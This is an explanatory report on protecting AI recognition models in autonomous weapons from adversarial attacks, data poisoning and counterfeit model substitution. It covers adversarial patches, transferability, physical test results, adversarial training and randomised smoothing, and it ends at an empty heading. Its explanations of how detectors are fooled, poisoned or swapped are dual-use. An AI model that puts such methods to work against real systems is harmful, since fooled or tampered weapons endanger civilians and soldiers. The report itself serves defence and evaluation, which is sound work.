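# Protecting Autonomous Weapons from Adversarial Attacks and Counterfeit AI Components

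## What has to be protected in an autonomous weapon, and from whom?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's standing policy on such weapons. Under the same policy, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Other governments and campaigners define autonomous weapons differently, and the lack of a settled meaning is the main complaint in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The same hardware can also fit either category. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators make the final decision on each target.

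A weapon can be autonomous without AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar emitters on its own and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. It does not need a learned model to home in on a radar signal. Newer weapons, however, depend on learned models. The V2U, a Russian munition that circles while searching for targets, reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage them without an operator.

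A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has fitted to data. Nobody writes its rules by hand. The learned model that matters most here is the object detector. For each region $x$ of a camera image it computes a score $f_w(x)$, say for "armoured vehicle", and the software reports a vehicle when the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Training is a search for the weights $w$ that make the average error over $n$ labelled examples as small as possible:

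$$w = \arg\min_{w'} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{w'}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label for example $x_i$, and $L$ measures how far the score is from that label. The formula doesn't define what a vehicle is, so the weights pick up whatever regularities separated the examples, which a person might never have chosen. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the example of an uncrewed ground vehicle that repeatedly encounters trees next to warehouses and comes to rely on the association, although the two are unrelated.

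Two more words need fixing. Reliability means that a system does its task at a known rate of success under stated conditions. Integrity means that data, a model or a device is what its rightful maker produced, with no unauthorised change. A weapon can have either without the other. An untouched detector with nothing but summer footage behind it has full integrity and may be useless in snow, while a tampered one may pass every test and fail only where an opponent wants it to. (Specialists in machine-learning security also speak of an "integrity attack" for anything that makes a model err, even when every file on the weapon is exactly as it should be. That is a looser use of the word.)

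### One drone, from camera to engagement

The example in this section is a small strike drone with an optical camera, a thermal camera and a detector for armoured vehicles. Its AI pipeline runs from data collection through training, storage and delivery to the model on board. The stages below largely follow those in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought teams to test military AI systems by attacking them.

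The cameras turn light and heat into numbers. An opponent can change what reaches them by painting or covering a vehicle, by building a decoy, or by directing light or other emissions at the sensor. If the drone also carries a satellite-navigation receiver, someone else can imitate the radio signals it accepts.

Footage from exercises and missions goes into a data store, where people or programs attach labels such as "tank" or "bus". Someone who gets into the store can swap labels, delete images or add new ones. DARPA describes an intruder who alters the training data so that the model works less well in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. Attackers can sometimes corrupt the data without breaking in. Developers often build on public data, which outsiders can alter at the source. A drone that records its missions for later retraining also records any scene the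 enemy stages for it.

Training turns the stored examples into weights. Few developers train a model from scratch, because it costs so much. As Puscas notes, they commonly adapt a large company's pre-trained model with a smaller dataset of their own, so malicious code or hidden behaviour in the downloaded model can end up in the weapon. An outside contractor handling the training could also deliberately make the detector misclassify certain targets.

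The finished weights are stored as a file in a model store until an update goes out. An opponent with write access to the store can edit the weights or replace the file. An opponent can also do this during delivery, whether over a network or from a maintenance laptop, or install an old version with known flaws as if it were the current one.

A small onboard computer runs the detector many times a second. An opponent might change the detector's weights in memory, or might earlier have slipped a chip or camera module that differs from the approved part into the supply chain. An opponent might also try to slow the detector down. Researchers have built inputs, called sponge examples, that make a neural network use far more energy and time than usual, and a late detection is of little use to a drone closing on a moving vehicle.

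In the last step, the drone's software decides whether to engage. It compares the score with the threshold, checks the type of target against a list and the position against the permitted area, and then attacks or keeps searching. An opponent could alter the list, the threshold or the map. Human approval, which an autonomous weapon doesn't require, may not catch the tampering. In one of Puscas's scenarios, an intruder tampers with the categories "enemy" and "non-enemy", a combat drone flags civilian buses as military vehicles, and the remote operators approve the strikes because they are short of time and reassured by a high confidence score.

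### False inputs, corrupted training, substituted components

The training formula gives a simple way to sort these threats. False inputs use paint, decoys, patches or spoofed signals to change $x$, which is what the finished detector observes. Corrupted training changes the examples or the procedure, so that a process that looks normal produces bad weights. Substituted components replace something already approved, whether the weights $w$, the program $f$, the threshold $t$ or the hardware that runs them.

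These attacks differ in how many drones they can affect. A painted vehicle misleads only the drones that have it in view. But drones of one type usually share one model, so a corrupted training set or a substituted update can affect the whole fleet, including drones that never come near the attacker.

The third kind of interference is sometimes called "algorithmic counterfeit", but this is not a settled technical term. The catalogue of attacks from the U.S. standards institute, NIST (2025), has an entry for supply-chain attacks but none for counterfeits. Here, "counterfeit model" means a model, update or component that someone passes off as the approved one. Even a perfectly good detector from an unapproved source is a counterfeit if it is supplied under the approved name. A detector that was trained on poisoned data and then approved through the official process is genuine, but may still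 be dangerous. Model signing, a cryptographic check on where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since, can expose the counterfeit, but the poisoned model will pass.

### How far the attacker can see in

An opponent's access to the model determines which of these attacks they can carry out. Security researchers grade that access by how much of the model's inner workings is open to the attacker.

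- White box: the attacker has everything, including the weights and the training data.
- Grey box: the attacker knows part of it, for instance the general design of the network but not its weights.
- Black box: the attacker cannot look inside, and at best can submit inputs and observe the outputs.
- Hidden box: the attacker cannot even do that, and has to work from how the weapon behaves in the open.

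The description of "hidden box" here is an interpretation. DARPA lists the term alongside "grey box" and "black box" as a case of reduced access but does not define it, and Puscas uses "black box" broadly enough to include an attacker with no access at all.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how the score responds to a small change in each pixel, and can test thousands of designs on a computer before painting one. An attacker who can see only the model's outputs needs many rounds of trial and error to do the same search. If the attacker can see neither, every trial means putting a real object in front of a real weapon and watching what happens. The result is also hard to interpret, since a drone that flew past because of the paint looks, from the ground, much like one that flew past for some other reason.

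An attacker's access can also improve over time. If a drone comes down behind enemy lines, the opponent may recover its computer and, unless the designers have protected the stored weights, gain white-box access to the model. If the developer built on a public model, the opponent can download the same one. An attacker who can record enough of a model's answers can build a close copy of it, a method that Puscas reports works best against grey boxes. Thefts like these are attacks on confidentiality. They do not make the weapon err by themselves, and their main use against a weapon is to prepare a more harmful attack.

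The published sources seem to disagree about how easy it is to attack military AI. Puscas cites a study of evasion, the technique of changing what a finished model receives, in which several versions of the attack took one afternoon and fewer than 20 lines of code each. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, infers that the barriers are low enough for non-state groups to compromise military operations. DARPA is more cautious because most earlier work assumed full white-box access and complete control over what the model received, so its results are an upper bound on what attackers can do, and nobody knows whether attacks reach that bound in the field. On its public programme page, *SABER*, the agency says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

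Attack code is easy to produce once an attacker has access, but getting access is harder. Who can carry out an attack therefore depends on the stage of the pipeline. Any enemy soldier can alter the scene in front of a camera, though without knowledge of the model they are mostly guessing. Corrupting the training data takes an insider, a supplier, an intruder or someone who can tamper with a public source. Replacing a model in storage or delivery takes the skills of a capable hacking group or intelligence service, or a person with legitimate access and bad intentions.

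### Misled without a break-in

Ordinary cybersecurity keeps intruders out of computers, and most of the pipeline needs it, since data stores, model stores and update links are all computers and networks. But it doesn't stop false inputs, which require no intrusion. A driver can park under a patterned net and bring the score below the threshold while the camera works, the weights match the approved file, the program runs as written, and the logs show no intrusion. NIST similarly distinguishes attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned models from attacks on the platforms that run them, which it leaves to traditional cybersecurity.

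In another of Puscas's scenarios, a rogue actor fails to break into a combat drone's software and instead paints military insignia on civilian buses and odd markings on the real targets. The drone flags the buses and misses the targets. The operators work out what has happened and hold fire, but they also switch off the recognition software, so the attacker has still deprived them of a capability.

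Detectors also have to be repaired differently from ordinary software. A programmer can fix a bug by rewriting the faulty lines, but a detector's error comes from the combined effect of a very large number of weights. The usual remedy is to retrain the detector, which may fix one weakness and create another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in a 2020 primer that such flaws often cannot be patched the way traditional software can, and that attackers can exploit some of them with little or no access to the victim's system.

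Defenders also have weaker guarantees than cryptographers, who can prove some of their schemes secure under stated conditions. NIST finds no comparable proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and says that people adopt many of the defences because they appear to work.

### Attack or ordinary error?

Learned models also fail without being attacked. They do well in conditions that resemble their training data but can break down abruptly outside them, a problem called distribution shift. A detector trained on thousands of pictures of ships may miss a ship in unfamiliar weather. Puscas imagines a surveillance drone whose vision-based navigation fails over a clutter of mountains, lakes and villages, so that it strays across a tense border. The neighbouring country may well take the flight for a provocation.

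From the outside, such errors and deliberate interference can look identical. The system may have missed the vehicle because of an adversarial patch or because of unusual light. The U.S. Department of Defense's definition of "failure" covers malfunctions and coding errors as well as jamming, spoofing, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. That suits a commander, for whom a strike on the wrong target is the same disaster whatever caused it. NIST excludes non-adversarial flaws from its taxonomy, which suits an engineer who has to design against an opponent.

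Part of the engineer's reason is that accuracy on a test range is a fair estimate of how the weapon copes with familiar conditions, but doesn't limit how often it can fail against an enemy. Suppose a detector errs on 10 of 1,000 test images. If the images in service resemble the test images, it will get about 1 in 100 wrong. But an opponent will look for what those ten images had in common and reproduce it, and the error rate could then be close to 100%. Opponents can also exploit accidental weaknesses. Someone who learns that a detector struggles with glare can wait until the sun is low.

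Investigators can sometimes identify the cause of a failure afterwards. If they recover the drone, they can compare its weights with the approved file to see whether someone substituted the model. If the weights match, the problem may still lie in the training data or the scene, and they need the recorded footage to check the scene. Repeated failures provide more evidence than a single one. Errors that vary with the weather suggest distribution shift, while errors that occur mainly around one enemy unit's vehicles suggest that the unit has found a way to fool the model. If there has been only one failure and the drone is not recovered, investigators may be unable to determine the cause.

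## Why can an altered object mislead a weapon's recognition software?

An evasion attack changes only the scene. It can work because a recognition model adds up a great many small contributions, and someone who knows how the model weights them can shift them all in the same direction.

### Many small pushes in one direction

The simplest recognition model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

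$$f_w(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose a grey image has 100 by 100 pixels, so $n$ is 10,000, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The weights, some positive and some negative, have an average absolute value of 0.01, and the software reports a vehicle when the score is above zero. The image shows a truck and scores 0.6.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens a pixel by 0.01 where its weight is positive and brightens it by 0.01 where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on average, so 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the software no longer reports a vehicle. Each pixel changes by only two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which a person would hardly notice.

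Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of $n$ random signs is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ in size, so the score moves by roughly 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. A deliberate change moves the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far, which is 100 times here and would be 1,000 times for a million-pixel image. A detector can therefore pass any number of tests on noisy images and still fail against a deliberate change no larger than the noise.

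Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set out this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, and 99% after they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased its error. That step is much bigger than the one in the example above, but people could still read the digits. They also trained small neural networks on digits with random noise added, to see whether this would protect against the attack. The networks still misread 86% to 90% of the attacked digits, about the same as a network trained without noise.

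According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change can flip a linear classifier's answer when the score is small compared with the overall size of the weights. In the example, the same change would not have flipped the answer for a truck that scored 3.0.

### From the linear picture to deep networks

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because it passes the image through many layers with non-linear steps between them. But an attacker who has the model can calculate its gradient, meaning how fast the score changes with each pixel of one particular image, and use that in place of the weights:

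$$f_w(x+\eta) \approx f_w(x) + \nabla_x f_w(x)\cdot\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is the change to the image. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step of this kind to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. The step changed each pixel by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record. The researchers concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

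That conclusion goes too far. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks respond along straight lines leading away from an image, and found that the response bends more in the attack direction than in a random one. So the linear approximation gives the attacker a good direction but predicts poorly how far the score will move. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews the rival explanations. One is that models learn regularities that help distinguish the categories but that a slight change can reverse. Researchers can train a classifier on adversarial examples alone, which is odd but rather convincing evidence for this explanation. If it is right, a less linear design won't solve the problem, and removing the fragile regularities will probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

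*ARMOR* (2026), a study of car detection from above, points out that a physical attacker, such as someone who paints a vehicle, controls only a small part of the image. The attacker can still shift the score just as much by making larger changes to those pixels. In the linear example, changing 200 pixels (2% of the image) by 0.5 each also shifts the score by 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.0. This is why printed adversarial patches tend to be garish, while digital attacks can be invisible.

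### Why a pattern made for one model can work on another

An attacker without the model's weights can design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target model, a property called transferability. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for a NATO-accredited centre, describes transferability as a way to approximate white-box access.

The linear example shows when this should succeed. If a second classifier's weights are the same size as the first's and have the same sign on 75% of the pixels, 7,500 of the changes push the score the intended way and 2,500 push it the other way, so the score still moves by 0.5 in the intended direction. If the signs agree on only half the pixels, the pushes cancel.

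Experiments with neural networks fit this explanation. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), attacks transferred 98% of the time between models with closely matching internal arrangements, 33% between partly similar ones and 5% between unrelated ones. Some of this similarity comes from shared origins. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended on whether two detectors shared a network design, pre-training or training data, and that the most important factor varied with the attack method. Deepfake detectors aren't vehicle detectors, but the finding suggests that military systems built from a public model may be vulnerable to attacks developed on that model.

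Buying models from several suppliers may protect less than it seems to. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that simple attacks transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but more strongly between classifiers hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked images). According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), this happens because hardened models come to rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, so a pattern that disrupts those parts in one model also disrupts them in the others.

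### From image file to physical object

A digital attacker edits the picture after the camera has taken it, but a physical attacker has to fix the pattern in advance and can't edit the resulting image. According to *AdvScene* (2026), a printed patch must still work after printing and image capture, despite sensor noise and changes in viewpoint, distance and light.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured several of these losses in a simulator, using printed-style decals on vehicles viewed from above. Distance reduced the decals' success the most. When each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre panel is only about 36 pixels across, and the camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel. Against a model to which the researchers had full access, the decal succeeded in 69% of near-overhead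 views from 19 to 30 metres up, but in under 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 29% almost directly overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. It varied less with light, from 11% to 17% depending on the time of day.

Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a colour chart to find which colours their printer could reproduce, then restricted the decal to those. The restriction weakened the attack on some models but strengthened it on others, so printing was less of an obstacle than one might expect.

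The biggest constraint may be that one object has to work in every view. In a test on 24 simulated overhead views, printable patterns computed separately for each view all succeeded. A single printable pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded on 10 of the same 24. Published pictures of a vehicle going undetected under a patch can therefore be misleading if someone made the patch for that one picture.

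Bad weather weakens adversarial patches, but it also makes the detector less accurate. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added artificial rain, fog, snow and other effects to aerial images. Their strongest patches cut the detector's scores by 67% to 86% without these effects, and by five to nine percentage points less with them. On images without patches, the same effects reduced the detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 56% to 34%.

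### Printed patches in front of real cameras

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) was the first large collection of physical tests. It used 60 printed patches designed against three publicly available detectors. The patches were meant to make a detector report something that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase, not to hide anything. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 pictures of them in public places with mobile phones, from whatever distance and angle they liked. The work came out of GARD, a DARPA programme on deception of AI, according to *GARD* (2022), a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

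| How often a patch produced a false detection | Pasted into digital images | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Any object | 65–77% | 17–38% |
| The object the designers intended | 9–27% | 2–11% |

The ranges cover the three detectors. The difference between the two columns can't be attributed only to photographing the patches instead of pasting them in digitally, because the patches also differed in size. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, and the photographed ones about 2%. Among small patches designed for and tested on one of the detectors, false detections of any kind fell from 80% when pasted to 41% when photographed, while detections of the intended object rose from 7% to 15%.

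The upper row also counts some fairly innocent mistakes, as square patches often registered as kites and round ones as doughnuts or frisbees. The experiment had no plain coloured card for comparison. The lower row matters more for a weapon, because mislabelling an object as a kite does no harm but mislabelling it as a tank might. On this evidence, producing a chosen false label is much harder than producing just any error.

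Hiding a vehicle from above is closer to what an army would want. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on or around three real cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 metres at a street and 60 metres at a car park, collecting 7,351 frames with and without the patterns. A patterned car kept between 20% and 75% of its normal detection score, depending on the car, the light and the pattern. Movement made little difference to how well the pattern worked on one car and made it slightly less effective on another.

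The effect of such a drop depends on the detection threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the software misses a car that keeps 20% of its score but still detects one that keeps 75%. The type of design that had done best on the computer also did worse than its rival outdoors. Woo and Lee reprint these street measurements, with credit, beside their own digital tests, so the two papers together report one physical experiment.

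The newest aerial test had a different result. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it, from distances that corresponded to realistic flying heights. In 21 usable pairs of photographs, the decal never hid the vehicle. That result does not rule out the 12.1% success rate found in simulation. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$, which drops below 5% only when $p$ exceeds 13.3%. The 21 pairs also came from only seven camera poses. If the pictures from one pose succeed or fail together, the test amounts to seven trials, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 35%. The decal succeeded once, at a closer range than the simulation covered, so the researchers left that success out of the count.

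Other recent tests were more favorable to the attacker, and they show that a defender can't count on a clear safe distance. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that volunteers wearing printed patches evaded person detectors, in 20 trials for every combination of distance and angle. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested patches on cut-outs and found that the effect generally faded, but with large unexplained spikes, and sometimes persisted at extreme angles.

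An attacker may be able to use a shadow instead of a print. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested two traffic-sign recognisers on images of signs with shadows across them. Accuracy fell from 95% to 56% for one and from 96% to 23% for the other. The accuracy of vision-language models, which process images and text together, fell by less than 8% on average across three driving tasks. But other researchers had developed the attacks against conventional networks, so the tests didn't measure how well vision-language models would withstand attacks designed for them. The tests used image collections and a driving simulator, not vehicles on a road.

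None of these numbers applies to thermal cameras or lidar. A thermal camera records heat, so a colour print that leaves the surface's heat emission unchanged should have little effect on it. The attacker would have to alter the heat pattern instead. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists a physical attack by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that uses two image collections containing thermal pictures. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so shape and reflectivity matter more than colour. A drone that compares several sensors is harder to mislead because one object has to fool all of them.

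### Camouflage and decoys

Traditional camouflage, such as a net or disruptive paint, lowers a vehicle's contrast and breaks up its outline, which removes information that people and models both use to recognize it. An adversarial pattern can push one model's score below the detection threshold while leaving the vehicle obvious to any human who looks at the picture, and may even draw attention to it.

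Covering part of an object, even with an untuned pattern, can hinder detection more than the literature on patches might suggest. In digital tests by Du and colleagues, random patterns cut detection scores by 22% to 51%, compared with 71% to 88% for the best tuned patterns. Woo and Lee found that random patterns lowered average precision from 56% to between 20% and 40%, while tuned ones lowered it to between 4% and 11%. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, an untuned decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors. Du and colleagues did not test a random pattern outdoors, so some of the effect they measured on real cars may have come from covering part of the car.

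A pattern tuned to fool one detector may not fool its replacement, and an operator who checks the image may notice something strange. Neither a new detector nor an operator helps much against a well-camouflaged vehicle, because the image doesn't contain the information needed to find it. Camouflage also requires no access to the model.

Decoys work by adding false evidence. A good dummy tank looks like a tank to both a pilot and a detector, so a detector that reports a tank has classified the appearance correctly. There is no sharp line between decoys and adversarial patches, though. Braunegg and colleagues noticed that some of their patches contained regions resembling the target object, such as apple-like shapes in a patch meant to register as an apple. Retraining can teach a model to ignore a known patch, but to identify a good enough dummy, the defender needs different information, such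 as heat, movement or a radar return.

### Test cars and real targets

None of the detectors in these experiments came from a weapon. The APRICOT detectors were trained on everyday photographs, and Du and colleagues used YOLOv3, a public detector they adapted to find cars from above. The researchers also usually had full access to at least one of the models they attacked.

They mostly scored single images, too, whereas a drone films its target continuously. Suppose a pattern hides a vehicle in 90% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden for 30 in a row would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. The real chance is higher by an unknown amount, because the same pattern under the same light tends to cause the same error repeatedly. As a drone approaches, it also gets a clearer picture of both the vehicle and the pattern, and in Shrestha and colleagues' simulations the decal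 worked best from close up.

Some researchers suspect that altered objects threaten overhead detectors less than early work implied. Shrestha and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patches against overhead detectors and found the attack substantially harder than under earlier test conditions. Alhajjar, however, argues that deliberate attacks are most likely in war, because militaries want to send autonomous systems into the areas where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. His examples of weapons that mistake friendly vehicles for hostile ones are hypothetical. But an army that holds the ground can try many patterns on many vehicles over months, much more than a university team can do with three cars.

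## Can the recognition model itself be made robust?

An opponent with months to try patterns will probably find one that fools an ordinary detector. The most direct defense is to change the detector, either by training it on attacked images or by running it inside a procedure whose output comes with a mathematical guarantee. Almost all the evidence on both methods comes from benchmark photographs, and very little comes from aerial footage.

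### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average error small even after an attacker has done their worst to every example:

$$w = \arg\min_{w'} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\eta \in S} L\big(f_{w'}(x_i+\eta),\, y_i\big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes $\eta$. It usually contains every $\eta$ that changes each pixel value by at most some limit, often 8/255, or about 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

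Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it by attacking their own model as it trains. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual procedure. For each training image, the software does the following:

1. It adds a small random change from the allowed set.
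2. It calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value and moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It pulls back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has taken ten steps.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image, usually balanced against the loss on the original.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier, an attacker who changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 could take 1.0 off a truck's score of 0.6. Suppose that 6,000 of those pixels are background and together add just 0.1 to the score. The attacker can take off 0.6 by changing them, far more than they contribute, so adversarial training will push their weights towards zero. Without them the truck scores 0.5 and the attacker can take off only 0.4, so the software still reports a vehicle.

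However, a half-hidden truck that used to score 0.05, thanks to the 0.1 from the background, now scores −0.05, so the software misses it even when nobody is attacking.

### Scores on the public leaderboard

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, keeps a public leaderboard of hardened models. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under all four. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain pictures 32 pixels across, in 10 and 100 categories respectively. ImageNet has ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories.

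| Test set and largest change per pixel value | Model | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Not hardened | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best hardened | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best hardened | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, not hardened | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, hardened in 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
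| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best hardened | 78.6% | 59.7% |

These figures cover only the models that anyone can download, and the full leaderboard has a few more. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) gives the CIFAR-10 model MeanSparse a robust accuracy of 75.3%, while Croce and colleagues list what appears to be the same model at 73.1%. Neither source explains the difference, but a stronger attack may have lowered the score after publication.

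The progress from 0% to 74% is real but has been slow. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the rise on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 71% over about six years. They found that extra computing power improves robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy, and that some of the best results were hard to reproduce exactly. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024.

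Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model tops the CIFAR-10 list, predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance with current methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. In their small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because the attack had altered some of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. So 100% is the wrong target, but the model still falls well short of the human score on what they call a "toy" dataset.

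### What hardening costs

A training step that includes a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Hardened models also need far more examples, and the best model in that study trained on 300 million artificial pictures. To do the same for armoured vehicles, a developer would first need an image generator that produces convincing pictures of the right vehicles from the right angles.

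The loss of accuracy on ordinary images is easy to overlook, because papers on hardened models seldom report the accuracy of an ordinary model of the same design. Bunzel made this comparison for the leaderboard's 186 hardened models. On ImageNet, where every hardened model had a matching ordinary one, hardening lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average. On the three smaller benchmarks, average losses among models with exact matches ranged from 4 to 14 points. The gap has narrowed over the years, but only two of the models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

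Whether the trade is worth it depends on how often the enemy attacks. Take the two ResNet-50 models in the table. On ordinary images, hardening loses 12.5 points, and on attacked images it gains 35. If a share $q$ of the images are attacked ones, the hardened model makes fewer mistakes overall only when

$$35\,q > 12.5\,(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q > 0.26$$

If fewer than about a quarter of the images carry an attack, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes than the hardened one. Printed patterns fool models less reliably than the digital attacks behind these numbers, which probably pushes the break-even point higher. But the calculation counts all mistakes equally, and an opponent will save the attack for the vehicles that matter most. A developer also has to check which mistakes make up the extra 12.5 points, because missing more tanks would make a hardened detector less useful, while mistaking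 more buses for tanks would make it more dangerous.

Hardening also does little for changes outside the allowed set, and can even make the model worse at handling them. Croce and colleagues report that on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with dense artificial fog, an ordinary model got 74% right, while three hardened models got between 22% and 39%. Adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of degraded image, so the fog result is not a general rule, but weapons do encounter fog. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found something similar on a smaller scale. Training on blurred pictures helped models cope with blur, and training on noisy pictures helped with noise, but neither gain carried over to the other problem.

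Adversarial patches and shadows both lie far outside the usual allowed set. A patch, for example, can change a pixel value by nearly the whole range from black to white. MohajerAnsari and colleagues hardened their two conventional traffic-sign recognisers without using any shadowed signs in training. Some protection still carried over to shadowed signs, where accuracy rose from 56% to 69% for one recogniser and from 23% to 60% for the other. But accuracy on normal signs fell sharply, from 95% to 74% and from 96% to 68%. A developer can add patches and shadows to the allowed set, but must anticipate such attacks before an enemy uses them.

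### A guarantee for small changes

A robust accuracy of 74% means that the attacks tested failed on 74% of the images, but a different attack might fool the model more often. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no change within a stated set can alter the model's output for a given image.

The best-known way to obtain one for a large network is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its current form in 2019. The software makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top label comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, no change smaller than the following radius can alter the output:

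$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The inverse of the normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Since $p_B$ can't exceed $1-p_A$, a simpler and slightly more cautious version is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value.

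This works because a small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so most copies the model could have received before the change are about as likely after it. In the worst case, a change of length $d$ cuts the top label's probability from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $d$ reaches $R$. The proof doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, so it applies to a network of any size.

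With noise of 0.5 and a top-label probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. Now compare a patch that covers 1% of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It covers about 502 pixels, and each has three colour values, which makes about 1,505 values. If the patch changes each by 0.5, its length is

$$\sqrt{1{,}505 \times 0.5^2} \approx 19.4$$

The patch is thirty times too big for the certificate. Changing a single pixel by 0.5 in all three colours is a change of length 0.87, which already exceeds the certificate's limit.

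A more confident model wouldn't increase the radius enough, because the software has to estimate $p_A$ from a finite number of copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the software can establish with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. To reach 19.4, the designer would have to raise $\sigma$ to about 5, which is five times the whole range from black to white. No vehicle would be recognisable through that much noise.

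Randomised smoothing of this kind is therefore suited to defending against faint changes spread over the whole image. An attacker who can only paint a vehicle will rarely produce such changes.

### Certificates for patches

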